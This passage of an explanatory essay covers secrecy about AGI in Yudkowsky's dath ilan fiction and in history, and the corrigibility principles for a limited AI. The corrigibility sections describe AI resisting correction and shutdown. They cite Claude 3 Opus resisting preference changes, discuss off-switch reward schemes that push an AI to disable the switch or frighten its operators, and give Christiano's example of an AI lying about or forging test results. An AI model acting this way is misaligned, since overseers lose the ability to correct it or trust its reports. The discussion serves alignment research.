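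A developer can keep its methods and models secret while the public debates whether anyone should build AGI, but the public can't have that debate if nobody may mention that AGI is possible. Dath ilan hides the methods, the models and the possibility of AGI, while most proposals for secrecy on Earth concern only methods or models.

### Szilard and the physicists

In dath ilan, Leo Szilard's counterpart could take her idea to the Keepers. The real Szilard had nobody like them to tell, so he tried to organize the physicists himself. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed what happened from letters and interviews.

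Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, soon after he fled the Nazis to England. If one neutron could make an atom release two more, each of those could do the same, and the energy would grow enormously. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Secrecy in science was foreign to British physicists, and they thought his reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he was then considering.

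In January 1939 Leo Szilard learned in New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, doubted that this happened, and answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" In a memoir published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. People now disagree about AGI in much the same way.

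On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject. He promised to send a cable if they agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable, and a letter from Fermi didn't mention secrecy. In March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Two teams at Columbia, including Szilard's, had just found the same thing. German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia the day before the Columbia physicists submitted their papers. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to keep the results secret, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to follow the majority, so he asked the journal to hold the papers. When news of the French article arrived, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard replied that the crucial number, how many neutrons each split releases on average, was still unpublished.

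Szilard's friends then proposed an arrangement. Physicists would send their papers to journals to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support, as did a group in Washington, and the editor of the main American physics journal was part of the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but went along with it. Joliot's was the only important group that had not joined.

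Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, and he needed to publish first to win money for research on nuclear power. He also thought that manuscripts passing around four countries would reach Germany anyway, and that bombs were many years away. A press report had wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already published his discovery. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the plan. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the plan more believable.

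On 22 April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split, above the true figure of about 2.5. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the article set off official research on nuclear energy in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) goes further and blames Joliot for causing several powers to start weapons programs. Weart's claim is safer, because official interest in uranium was still far from a decision to build a bomb.

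Each extra laboratory made the agreement more fragile, just as each extra person who knows dath ilan's secret makes it harder to keep. Bostrom and two colleagues later named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When anyone in a group can act alone, the person who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone.

### What the physicists did manage to hide

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he asked for secrecy about particular results. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon and found it absorbed extremely few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement. But the physicist who oversaw their group eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret.

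German scientists later measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They switched to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publication of Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's study casts more doubt on how much the secrecy mattered, because the German project fell far behind the American one for several unrelated reasons.

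That spring, Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner didn't realize it did. Around the beginning of June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, whom Szilard had talked to at length about secrecy, took charge of a new committee and asked journal editors to send it papers on fission before printing them. In mid-June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of Turner's route because they hadn't seen the connection. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped settle the argument in favour of secrecy. Within weeks, Breit's committee was holding back all sensitive American papers, with no help from the government.

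By then France was collapsing, and physicists who had opposed secrecy felt they were practically at war. A year earlier, a general fear about a possible weapon hadn't been enough to persuade them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded from their absence that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

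### Roko's basilisk

Yudkowsky's best-known attempt at suppression involved a much stranger idea. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a benevolent future superintelligence might punish people who had known about the dangers of AI but hadn't given all their spare money to reduce them. Fear of punishment would make people give more, which would make a good outcome more likely. The machine would particularly target people who had thought about this argument, so reading it would supposedly put you in danger. Roko presented this as a reason not to build such a machine.

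The simplest objection is that the machine couldn't change the past, so once it existed, punishing anyone would be a waste of effort. Yudkowsky's decision theory complicates this, because it allows agents to cooperate by predicting each other's choices, and a threat might work in a similar way. But the threat would only work on a person who knew the machine's reasoning in far more detail than anybody does. Most LessWrong users rejected the argument.

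Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject on the site for several years. He later said that he had never thought Roko's version was right, but had worried that somebody might find a version that worked. He was also shocked that someone who thought he had found a dangerous idea would immediately post it on the internet.

According to LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk*, the ban backfired. RationalWiki, a site that often criticized LessWrong, became the main source on the affair, and in 2014 *Slate* called Roko's idea the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Many outsiders assumed that Yudkowsky had banned the argument because his readers believed it. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that the readers could hardly correct this impression while the ban lasted.

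In a paper published a year after the ban, Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires because people infer that a secret must be valuable. The warning fits this case well. Yudkowsky could delete posts on one forum but not on the rest of the internet. If he had left the post up with the objections underneath, probably few people would have heard of it.

His rule also barred experts from explaining why a dangerous-looking idea fails, in case somebody fixed the flaw. That makes some sense for a method of making a virus deadlier. But when an argument frightens people, the rule keeps them from hearing the objections, which are the best remedy.

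### Research behind closed doors

MIRI's *2018 Update*, by executive director Nate Soares, announced that most of the organization's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Researchers would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because publication would improve safety in a specific way.

Soares worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and gave two examples from mathematics to illustrate the uncertainty. Interval arithmetic tracks how large the errors in a calculation could be, which makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't make the computer faster. A safety discovery like that would be harmless to share. Probability theory helped researchers invent programs that can recognize a cat in a photograph, though the theory can't do this by itself. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of discovery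 it would make.

He also had a more practical reason. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided some lines of thought because they might later have to worry about publishing the results. They reported thinking more freely at private retreats where everybody knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The policy let them develop an idea before judging its dangers.

Soares expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, get criticism from outsiders, work with other groups, and show donors that the research deserved support. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought MIRI's decision was useful at least as an experiment that others could learn from.

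The experiment is hard to interpret. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push that began in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. The failure may have had nothing to do with secrecy, since alignment is difficult and published research hasn't solved it either. But outsiders couldn't look for mistakes in work they hadn't seen, and they still can't tell whether any of it was dangerous.

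MIRI's fear of helping developers also depended on AGI being far off. In its 2018 announcement, MIRI conceded that its theories would be less likely to influence anyone's progress towards AGI if existing methods were already close to it. Those methods improved faster than some people at MIRI expected, so the policy probably prevented less harm than its designers hoped.

### Holding back a model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, but released only a small version. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 12 times as many as the released version. OpenAI said it was holding back the full model because of concerns about "malicious applications", such as fake news, impersonation and spam, and described the decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure.

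OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Critics had accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. OpenAI could answer that it had used the nine months to look for harm before a full release it couldn't reverse.

Delaying the release kept less secret than it seemed to. OpenAI withheld the data, but its paper described how GPT-2 worked, and in August two computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy of the full model. They estimated that training it took about $50,000 worth of computing. Today's strongest models cost far more to train, so withholding one delays others for longer, but the length of the delay still depends on how quickly the nearest competitor can catch up.

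Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies first so that they could prepare for its hacking ability. This was a stronger case for delay than OpenAI's in 2019 because it was more specific and made clear what should happen during the delay. Defenders could use the time to fix flaws, and it matters less who can find a flaw once it has been fixed.

But Anthropic didn't hide Mythos's existence, and couldn't have while asking other companies to prepare. Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it. Rival developers and defenders both learned from the announcement that a language model could reach this level of hacking, and the rivals also learned that the goal was worth pursuing.

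Keeping a model completely secret would avoid this, but then outside researchers couldn't test it and voters couldn't object to it. Bostrom also considers a country whose weapons are far ahead of its rivals'. If leaks limit its lead to about one generation, inventing new weapons faster mostly speeds up weapons development on both sides. An AI company that builds a much stronger model for internal use may be in the same position, because a spy or a departing employee can carry away more than the company intended to reveal.

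### Whether the warnings created the builders

The best argument for silence about AGI is that warning people about it also attracts some of them to it. If people hear that a machine could outthink all of humanity, some will be frightened, some will want to own it, and some will decide out of fear that they had better build it before somebody worse does.

The founders of the leading companies provide some evidence for this. In a blog post in February 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May he wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December.

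In a 2023 tweet, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* cites Altman's description of him as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman had a reason to tease a prominent critic, but in messages from 2015 he also described how fear of AI led to building it.

DeepMind's history is similar. Shane Legg helped start the company in 2010 to build AI, and in 2011 he said AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel.

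Some of this influence came from enthusiasm rather than warnings. When Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, then under another name, in 2000, he wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because he assumed it would also be more moral. He changed his mind within about three years. An investor who became interested in AI through him could have been responding to the promise, the danger or both. The introduction to Thiel also helped DeepMind independently of anyone's warnings.

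It is harder to say how much sooner AGI will arrive as a result. University researchers showed in 2012 that large neural networks could recognize images far better than older programs, and Google employees invented the transformer in 2017 while working on translation. Neither advance depended on fear of extinction. But OpenAI did more than anyone to show what much larger transformers could do, and the success of ChatGPT pushed its competitors to move faster. The warnings could plausibly have brought AGI forward by a few years, though nobody can observe what would have happened if Yudkowsky had kept quiet.

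In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had hurt humanity's chances of survival so badly that nothing else Musk had done could make up for it. If Altman is right that Yudkowsky inspired the launch, Yudkowsky shares some of the responsibility.

The same warnings also created most of the field of alignment research. Suppose silence would have given 20 researchers 30 years to work on the problem, while publicity gave 1,000 researchers 20 years. That is 600 researcher-years with silence and 20,000 with publicity. But Soares argued in the 2018 announcement that some insights have to wait for earlier ones to mature. If alignment is like that, extra people can't fully replace the lost decade, and publicity's advantage is much smaller than the difference in totals.

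### Before and after people start building

One argument for openness is that secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. The German physicists' error about carbon lasted partly because nobody published the correct number. That was lucky for their enemies, but an alignment researcher who makes an equally bad mistake in secret could endanger everyone. Restraint also depends on people knowing what others have agreed to. Joliot refused Szilard's plan partly because he couldn't see how much support it already had. In a democracy, people can't consent to a risk, or to the strict laws that might prevent it, if nobody tells them about the risk.

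These arguments are weakest while nobody is building the dangerous technology. In 1935 Szilard was almost alone in thinking seriously about chain reactions. A secret patent did the world very little harm, and there was no project for the public to stop. Dath ilan's leaders were in roughly this position when they hid AGI, and as long as they kept it secret, nobody started building it.

Once several groups are building AGI, they already have the most dangerous knowledge about it. Silence about AGI now would leave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well informed as before, but it would hide the danger from voters and most officials, the people who could restrain those companies.

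Earth may never have had the chance to keep the idea of AGI secret the way dath ilan does. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in print in 1965, before Yudkowsky was born, and novelists had imagined dangerous machines even earlier. Yudkowsky couldn't have kept the idea secret, but he could have drawn less attention to it, and Bostrom is right that publicity can do harm even when an idea is already public.

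That is the main reason Yudkowsky can defend dath ilan's silence in fiction and still campaign on Earth. His essays say that the surviving worlds have a plan that isn't secret, and after 2022 his organization, MIRI, had additional reasons to speak. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) explains that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, while the public was taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum that year by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

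Michael Vassar, who used to run MIRI, gives a blunter explanation in a conversation that the writer Zack Davis published. He says he and Yudkowsky found cab drivers and shop workers more sensible about extinction than educated people, who tended to treat it as part of the natural cycle of life. He thinks this is why Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for ordinary readers.

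One of Bourgon's colleagues at MIRI added a dissent to his announcement of the change, arguing that technical evidence aimed at government advisers and the heads of AI laboratories would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Bourgon wrote that efforts to change policy seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but he thought every other plan was even less likely to work.

MIRI still supports some secrecy. The treaty its researchers drafted in 2025 would stop people from publishing better ways to train general-purpose AI. The researchers want everyone to know that AGI is dangerous, but as few people as possible to know how to build it. By 1940, any physicist could read that a uranium bomb might be possible, so Szilard's campaign that year had a similar aim.

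A public warning about AGI can still lead people to build it, but it probably does less harm than it did in 2010, when there were hardly any well-funded AGI companies and one more made a big difference. Another would make little difference now. Governments are the greater worry, because some could spend more than any company, and a minister may pay more attention to the promise of decisive power than to the warning that everyone dies. Szilard took the same risk in 1939, when he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were feasible. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee on uranium. According to MIRI's study, the committee probably didn't cause the later rush to build the bomb. Still, the episode shows how easily a government can take a warning as a reason to start its own research.

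## What the secret project would build

Dath ilan's leaders hide AGI from the public but intend to build it. A passage from *Project Lawful*, reposted on LessWrong in *Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility* (Udell, 2022), describes their plan. Researchers in the Basement of the World are preparing to build a superintelligence that people could trust with the whole future. They have also worked out the theory of a much more limited machine, which they would build only in an emergency.

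### A god that has to be right

The narrator calls the superintelligence a god. Its first version wouldn't have to be perfect, because it would examine and correct itself, but it would have to be good enough for those corrections to produce the right final version. They could produce several different final versions, each of which would judge itself to be right, and nobody could undo a mistake afterwards.

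The researchers therefore worry about losses that most people on Earth would find tiny. According to the narrator, they are mainly trying to avoid missing 1 percent of the future's possible value, and only secondarily to prevent complete disaster. Kwa asked under the post whether this meant a future 99 percent as good as it could be or a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Udell had assumed the former, but the expected loss is the same in both cases. Either reading is hard to reconcile with the 97 percent chance of solving alignment that Yudkowsky gives dath ilan. If the other 3 percent means losing everything, the expected loss is three times as large as a certain loss of 1 percent, and the researchers should still be thinking mostly about disaster.

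Since dath ilan loses so little by delaying, the researchers want to wait for at least one more generation of even smarter colleagues before trying anything for real.

Keltham sees Pharasma, the goddess who judges Golarion's dead, as a warning about building a god slightly wrong. He guesses that somebody in an earlier universe tried to build a god with human values. Perhaps nearly everyone there who traded in souls was doing something evil, so the new god learned to count all soul trading as evil. Asmodeus can now send basically innocent people to Hell by getting them to use money backed by souls. Keltham wishes Pharasma had been entirely inhuman, because then she wouldn't care about punishing anyone. If he had to build a god, he would give it one narrow problem and keep his own values out of it.

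### A machine for emergencies

The Basement's plan depends on having time. Dath ilan has searched the sky for dangerous asteroids and comets and found none. If the researchers suddenly had to hurry, they would build what the narrator calls a Thing, which would solve one problem and do nothing else. They haven't built one in advance because they compare it to a bomb, which its builders should expect to explode.

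The Basement also sees the need for restraints as a bad sign, because it means the builders have already made a machine that would hurt people if it could. In a correct design, the builders and the machine want the same things, which the Basement calls "unity of will".

The passage lists sixteen principles for designing a limited machine and attributes them to the Basement. Yudkowsky confirms this in *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), where he challenged readers to write a better list before he published his. (A "tag" is a single post in a glowfic thread.) As far as he knew, he had invented every principle of this kind except myopia and a method called quantilization.

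The principles are meant to make a machine corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, modification and shutdown by its operators. Researchers at MIRI proposed this goal in 2014 so that developers who gave an AI the wrong aims could still fix it.

### Designing one medicine

Suppose a new virus is spreading through dath ilan, and the Basement builds a limited machine to design a medicine. The operators want one molecule that cuts the virus's growth in human cells by 99 percent and doesn't harm mice at ten times the dose.

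"Taskishness" means that the job has limits on time, space, knowledge and effort, such as 30 days on one set of computers. The operators also have to say how certain the machine should be of success. If it scores higher for being 99.99 percent sure than for being 99.9 percent sure, it has a reason to keep running tests and to take over more laboratories. Yudkowsky's example is an enchanted broom that floods a workshop because its owner told it to fill a cauldron without setting any limits. Each step has limits too, so the machine might examine ten weak points in the virus and spend five minutes on each.

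Under "mild optimization", the machine accepts the first molecule that is good enough. The molecule that scores highest on one measure is likely to be extreme in other ways too. For example, it might bind so tightly to the virus because it binds to everything.

The researcher Jessica Taylor invented a mathematical version of this idea, called quantilization. The machine starts from a trusted source of proposals, such as molecules that human chemists would suggest, and picks at random from the best fraction *q* of them. The expected harm from its pick is at most 1/*q* times that from an ordinary proposal. If one proposal in a million would be disastrous, picking from the best 1 percent raises the risk to at most one in 10,000.

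The machine's scores also run only from 0 to 1, and it stops and raises an alarm if its plan depends on a possibility less likely than one in a million. Without these limits, a one in a trillion chance of saving a quadrillion future people would count as much as saving 1,000 people for certain, and could outweigh everything the machine had learned in the laboratory.

"Low impact" rules out side effects that the task doesn't need, such as releasing engineered bacteria to spread the drug. But a medicine that works has enormous effects, since the people it saves go on living. A machine told to change as little as possible might cure its patients and then make sure they died. The principle therefore exempts effects that almost any ordinary solution would have. The narrator admits that this is much harder to express in mathematics than in words, especially for a machine that learns its own model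 of the world.

"Myopia" means splitting the work into short stages. One copy of the machine finds a weak point in the virus, another designs the molecule and another plans production, and none looks beyond its own stage. This prevents a copy from shaping its work to serve a plan months ahead. But a copy that looks only 30 days ahead also won't notice that its molecule causes cancer after ten years, so a separate program checks for long-term effects and answers only yes or no.

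The designing program must not use those answers to improve its designs. Suppose 999 in 1,000 candidate molecules cause long-term harm, and the checker approves every safe one but misses 1 percent of the harmful ones. If the search continues until a molecule passes, that molecule has about a 91 percent chance of being harmful. The operators should instead respond to a warning by stopping to find out what is wrong.

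"Conceptual legibility" means that the machine works in concepts its operators share, so chemists can inspect its internal workings and see which part of the molecule is supposed to block which part of the virus. Otherwise the machine would have to explain an incomprehensible design in a message written to make people feel they understand it, and such a message could easily mislead them.

Operators must also be able to switch off the machine and stop anything it has set in motion. If it has ordered a laboratory to produce the drug, they must be able to cancel the order. This guards against a machine that has an off switch but has already created other machines without one.

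The principle Yudkowsky calls "behaviorism" forbids the machine from modeling other minds in detail. If the machine did so, it might imagine hostile aliens who will punish it unless it changes the drug to suit them, and give in to the threat. A detailed enough model of a mind might also be conscious and able to suffer.

The remaining principles would work like this:

| Principle | What it forbids here | What could go wrong otherwise |
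|---|---|---|
| Conservatism | An exotic molecule when a small change to a known drug would do | Strange solutions bring strange side effects |
| Operator-looping | Deciding which side effects are acceptable when doctors could decide | The machine makes a dangerous judgement that people could have made |
| Whitelisting | Using any ingredient that isn't on an approved list | It uses something nobody thought to ban |
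| Domaining | Studying politics or its own computers | It combines different kinds of knowledge into a dangerous plan |
| Design-space anti-optimization separation | Giving it a full description of what people value | One flipped sign makes it pursue whatever people hate most |
| Unpersonhood | Making it conscious | The builders create a person just to do a job |

The sixteenth principle is to make the machine understand corrigibility well enough to invent the rules its builders forgot. The Basement wouldn't attempt this in a hurry, because anyone who could build such a machine reliably should be building the god instead.

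### Where the principles conflict

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who reviewed the list in 2024, doubts that a machine could be both legible and behaviorist. Such a machine would have to work in its operators' concepts without modelling how they think. It would also have to tell the difference between an operator who says "shut down" and one who is explaining what to do when somebody says it. The builders could partly avoid this problem by writing the shared vocabulary themselves, which seems feasible for chemistry but harder for an unexpected instruction during an emergency.

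Domaining conflicts with low impact. A machine limited to knowledge of chemistry and virology can't predict that making its drug will use up an ingredient hospitals need for something else. The checking program needs broader knowledge, which makes it more dangerous. The list allows checkers somewhat more power than designers for this reason, but separating the checker from the designer can also hide a problem. In Harms's example, a myopic machine designs a car with a dangerous AI inside it. The designer doesn't consider the consequences, and the checker can't see the designer's reasoning, so neither detects the danger.

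### Whether the limits would last

The main objection to all these limits is that a capable machine might remove them. Keltham gives the basic argument in *the meeting of their minds*, another thread of *Project Lawful*. A coherent mind almost never changes its own utility function, the scale on which it ranks outcomes, because the changed mind would make different choices in at least some possible situations, and the present mind would rank those choices as worse. Operators who correct a machine's goals impose this kind of change.

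*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), a LessWrong post that reprints MIRI's online notes to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, goes through several ways to build an off switch. Suppose the medicine machine scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and its expected score is 0.9 if the operators leave it alone. If the score depends only on the medicine, the machine can raise its expected score by disabling the switch.

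Engineers could instead reward the machine for the medicine if nobody presses the switch, and for a clean shutdown if somebody does. Suppose the machine expects to score 0.9 on the medicine. If a clean shutdown scores 1, the machine gains 0.1 by frightening its operators into pressing the switch. If a clean shutdown scores 0.8, it gains 0.1 by stopping them. The engineers could set the shutdown score to 0.9 to match, but if a promising molecule then fails a test and the expected score for the medicine falls to 0.4, the machine would gain 0.5 from being shut down.

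MIRI held workshops on this problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, but nobody found a good solution. In dath ilan, the problem "presents no challenge at all", and the narrator adds that anyone who couldn't solve something so simple would obviously die if they built a Thing.

In response to Yudkowsky's challenge, Jan Kulveit suggested a machine whose ultimate goal is to stop existing once it has finished its task. Another reader objected that a powerful machine with this goal might destroy the world to prevent anyone from rebuilding the machine.

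MIRI argues in its notes that the difficulty goes beyond off switches. A machine that is good at solving problems is good at getting around obstacles, including safeguards, so making it more capable tends to make it less corrigible. It cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences changed, as people at MIRI had for years expected AI to do.

The Basement's other principles would weaken this incentive. A machine that receives the maximum score for an adequate molecule gains nothing by resisting shutdown once it has made one. Until then it still has some reason to resist, though less because the task is short and the target modest. These limits help only if they survive the process that makes the machine capable, and MIRI doubts they would.

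The philosopher Elliott Thornley questions the assumption that a capable agent must rank every pair of outcomes. He would train agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they wouldn't give up anything to influence the timing. Harms replied that such an agent could still do terrible damage for reasons unrelated to shutdown. It might also build a helper without the same restraint because that kind is easier to make.

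In his answer to Yudkowsky's challenge, Paul Christiano argued that a long list of principles is the wrong way to think about corrigibility. He imagined an AI that breaks a vase while cleaning a house. It could admit this, clean up silently, hide the evidence badly, or buy an identical vase and lie convincingly. The owner would rate the first three progressively lower, but would rate the lie highest because it would go unnoticed. Christiano thinks the badly rated behavior in the middle forms a natural gap between corrigible and incorrigible machines, which could make corrigibility easier to learn.

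He admits he doesn't know how to keep a machine on the right side of the gap. The medicine machine might report a failed safety test today because its forgeries would be clumsy, then stop reporting failures once it could forge results perfectly.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms (2024), in *0. CAST* ("corrigibility as singular target"), proposes that developers make corrigibility an AI's only goal. The AI would design a medicine because its operators had asked for one, and would have no separate desire to cure people that could outweigh an order to stop. Harms thinks that willingness to be shut down, caution and low impact all follow from one fairly simple idea that an AI could learn. This is close to the sixteenth principle, which the Basement would leave out of a rushed machine.

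Harms's best argument is that an almost corrigible AI might help its makers make it fully corrigible, while an AI with slightly wrong values has a reason to defend those values. But a corrigible AI would also help a tyrant, so he insists that a superintelligence should answer only to wise representatives. In dath ilan those would presumably be the Keepers, and the doubts about who checks them would all apply.

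Harms also proposed a formula for corrigibility, but later added a note that it had "failed catastrophically". The formula rewards an AI for serving whatever wishes people express. It then subtracts a baseline, which is how well things would go, by those same wishes, if people asked for what they really wanted, so an AI can raise its score by making the baseline worse.

Suppose two sets of wishes are equally likely. An outcome is worth 1 by the set it serves and 0 by the other, or −1 by both if the AI ruins the world. An obedient AI scores 0.5. An AI that obeys only when people ask for something they don't really want, and otherwise ruins the world, scores 1.

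Harms still favours CAST, but in November 2025 he became less confident that developers could reach it by gradual correction. A small change to an AI's network may greatly change how corrigible the AI is, and the visible signs of a problem may disappear before the problem does. A mechanic who stops an engine from rattling can drive the car to check that the fault is gone, but the equivalent test of a superintelligence could kill everyone. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, recorded that autumn, the former MIRI researcher Jeremy Gillen doubted that attempting CAST would make an early superintelligence behave any better.

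In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) adapted the proposal to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current AI. But when Rob Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, essentially no experiments had tested the proposal.

The same month, Hudson (2025) published a related method, with some experiments, in *Corrigibility Transformation*. The AI predicts how much reward an action would bring if it could block all later updates without penalty, and it chooses on that basis without looking further ahead. Actually blocking an update then gains it nothing, because the prediction already assumes updates are blocked. Hudson shows that this can turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one, and reports corrigible behavior in simple grid worlds and in language models given the goal as a written instruction. These are useful first tests, but none involved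 an AI capable of outwitting its operators.

Yudkowsky's passage gives no method for training a machine to follow any of its principles. It reads as though engineers write the machine's thoughts line by line and can choose a loop that runs ten times over one that runs forever. Today's developers can put a 30-day limit on a program, but they can't write "low impact" into a neural network. They can only reward behavior that looks low-impact, and the network may learn to avoid only the side effects that testers notice. MIRI's notes compare this to teaching addition with a few examples, such as 2 + 7 = 9, when nobody knows the general rule, so nobody can check whether the student has learned it.

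## Other fictional societies that restrain dangerous inventions

Dath ilan holds AGI back to give its researchers time to learn how to build it safely. For about four hundred years, writers have imagined societies that restrain dangerous inventions, but hardly any of the older fictional societies intend to build what they forbid later.

### Bensalem and Erewhon

In Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, an unfinished story printed in 1627, European sailors find a Pacific island called Bensalem. Its most admired institution is Salomon's House, a research college whose fellows have invented submarines, new kinds of gunpowder, and fires that burn in water. The fellows meet to decide which discoveries to publish and swear an oath to conceal the rest. They reveal only some of these secrets to the state.

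According to *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, an essay on the story, the college has only 36 fellows for a country with 5,600 miles of coastline. They tour the main cities and announce "such new profitable inventions as we think good", but the city where the sailors are staying hasn't had a visit for twelve years. A group this small can keep a secret, since by the formula Grimes applied to conspiracies, 36 people would have about a 1.5 percent chance of exposing it in a century. Dath ilan's two million researchers would probably expose theirs within months.

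Bensalem also hides from other countries. It sends out ships under false flags to collect foreign knowledge, and nearly every stranger who lands there chooses to stay. Thirteen have gone home, and an official assumes that listeners took their stories for dreams.

Bacon's fellows are the closest precedent for the Keepers, and Bensalem has a similar problem, because nobody outside the college can tell whether it is hiding the right things. But the highest Keeper had to persuade elected politicians before she could act, while Bacon's fellows don't need anyone's approval. The fellows also restrict only publication, and can investigate whatever they like inside the college.

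Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) is a satire about a country hidden behind mountains, where people have given up machines. When the narrator arrives, officials confiscate his watch and put him in prison. He learns that Erewhon's machines were once more advanced than Europe's, but people gave them up after a professor wrote a book arguing that machines would evolve to replace humans.

The professor isn't reassured that machines have little consciousness now, because a mollusc doesn't have much either and machines have developed far faster than animals ever did. He also thinks people will willingly keep adopting better machines despite the danger, because whoever adopts one gains by it. Giving up steam power all at once would already cause anarchy, so a ban will do more harm the longer people wait. Butler had tried out the idea in an 1863 newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines".

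Convinced, the Erewhonians destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years and outlawed new inventions. They settled on the 271-year limit after long wrangling over whether washerwomen could keep a certain kind of mangle. A civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" then killed about half the population. By the time the narrator arrives, the fear has faded. Scholars collect bits of old machinery as antiquities, and nobody thinks of using them.

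### *Dune* and *Anathem*

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place more than 10,000 years after the Butlerian Jihad, a crusade against computers and robots that lasted almost a century. Readers usually take the name as a reference to Samuel Butler. The survivors wrote a commandment into their scripture: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

Their reason differs from Butler's. One of Herbert's characters explains that people had handed their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, but this only let other people who owned machines enslave them. The danger she describes is a concentration of human power. In prequels that Herbert didn't write, the machines themselves rule.

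Herbert's empire trains people to do the work of computers. Mentats perform calculations and analysis in their heads, and navigators guide starships by taking spice, a drug that lets them glimpse the future. Spice comes from a single planet, so anyone who can threaten the supply can hold the empire to ransom, as the hero does. The ban has therefore replaced one concentration of power with another. The ban also has gaps. The planets Ix and Richese escaped the worst of the crusade and still specialize in advanced machinery, and in the later novels Ixian machines take over the navigators' work.

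In Neal Stephenson's *Anathem* (2008), society on the planet Arbre restrains its scholars by separating them from their tools. After an ancient, poorly remembered catastrophe, the scholars moved into walled communities resembling monasteries. The gates open for ten days once a year, once a decade, once a century or once a millennium, depending on a scholar's vows. The scholars own almost nothing, and their rules bar them from using computers, altering genes or making new kinds of matter. People outside have plenty of gadgets but little interest in theory.

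This arrangement hasn't made the outsiders feel safe. They have sacked the communities three times and taken away more of the scholars' tools afterwards. Isolation also makes the scholars harder to watch, and some of those behind the thousand-year gates have developed abilities that everyone else thinks are only legends. Then an alien ship appears, and the government has to call the scholars out to deal with it.

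Arbre's walls keep people who understand dangerous ideas from building anything. Dath ilan also shuts such scholars away, but it gives them the forbidden tools so that they can build something in the Basement without anyone else learning how.

### Scenarios of a real slowdown

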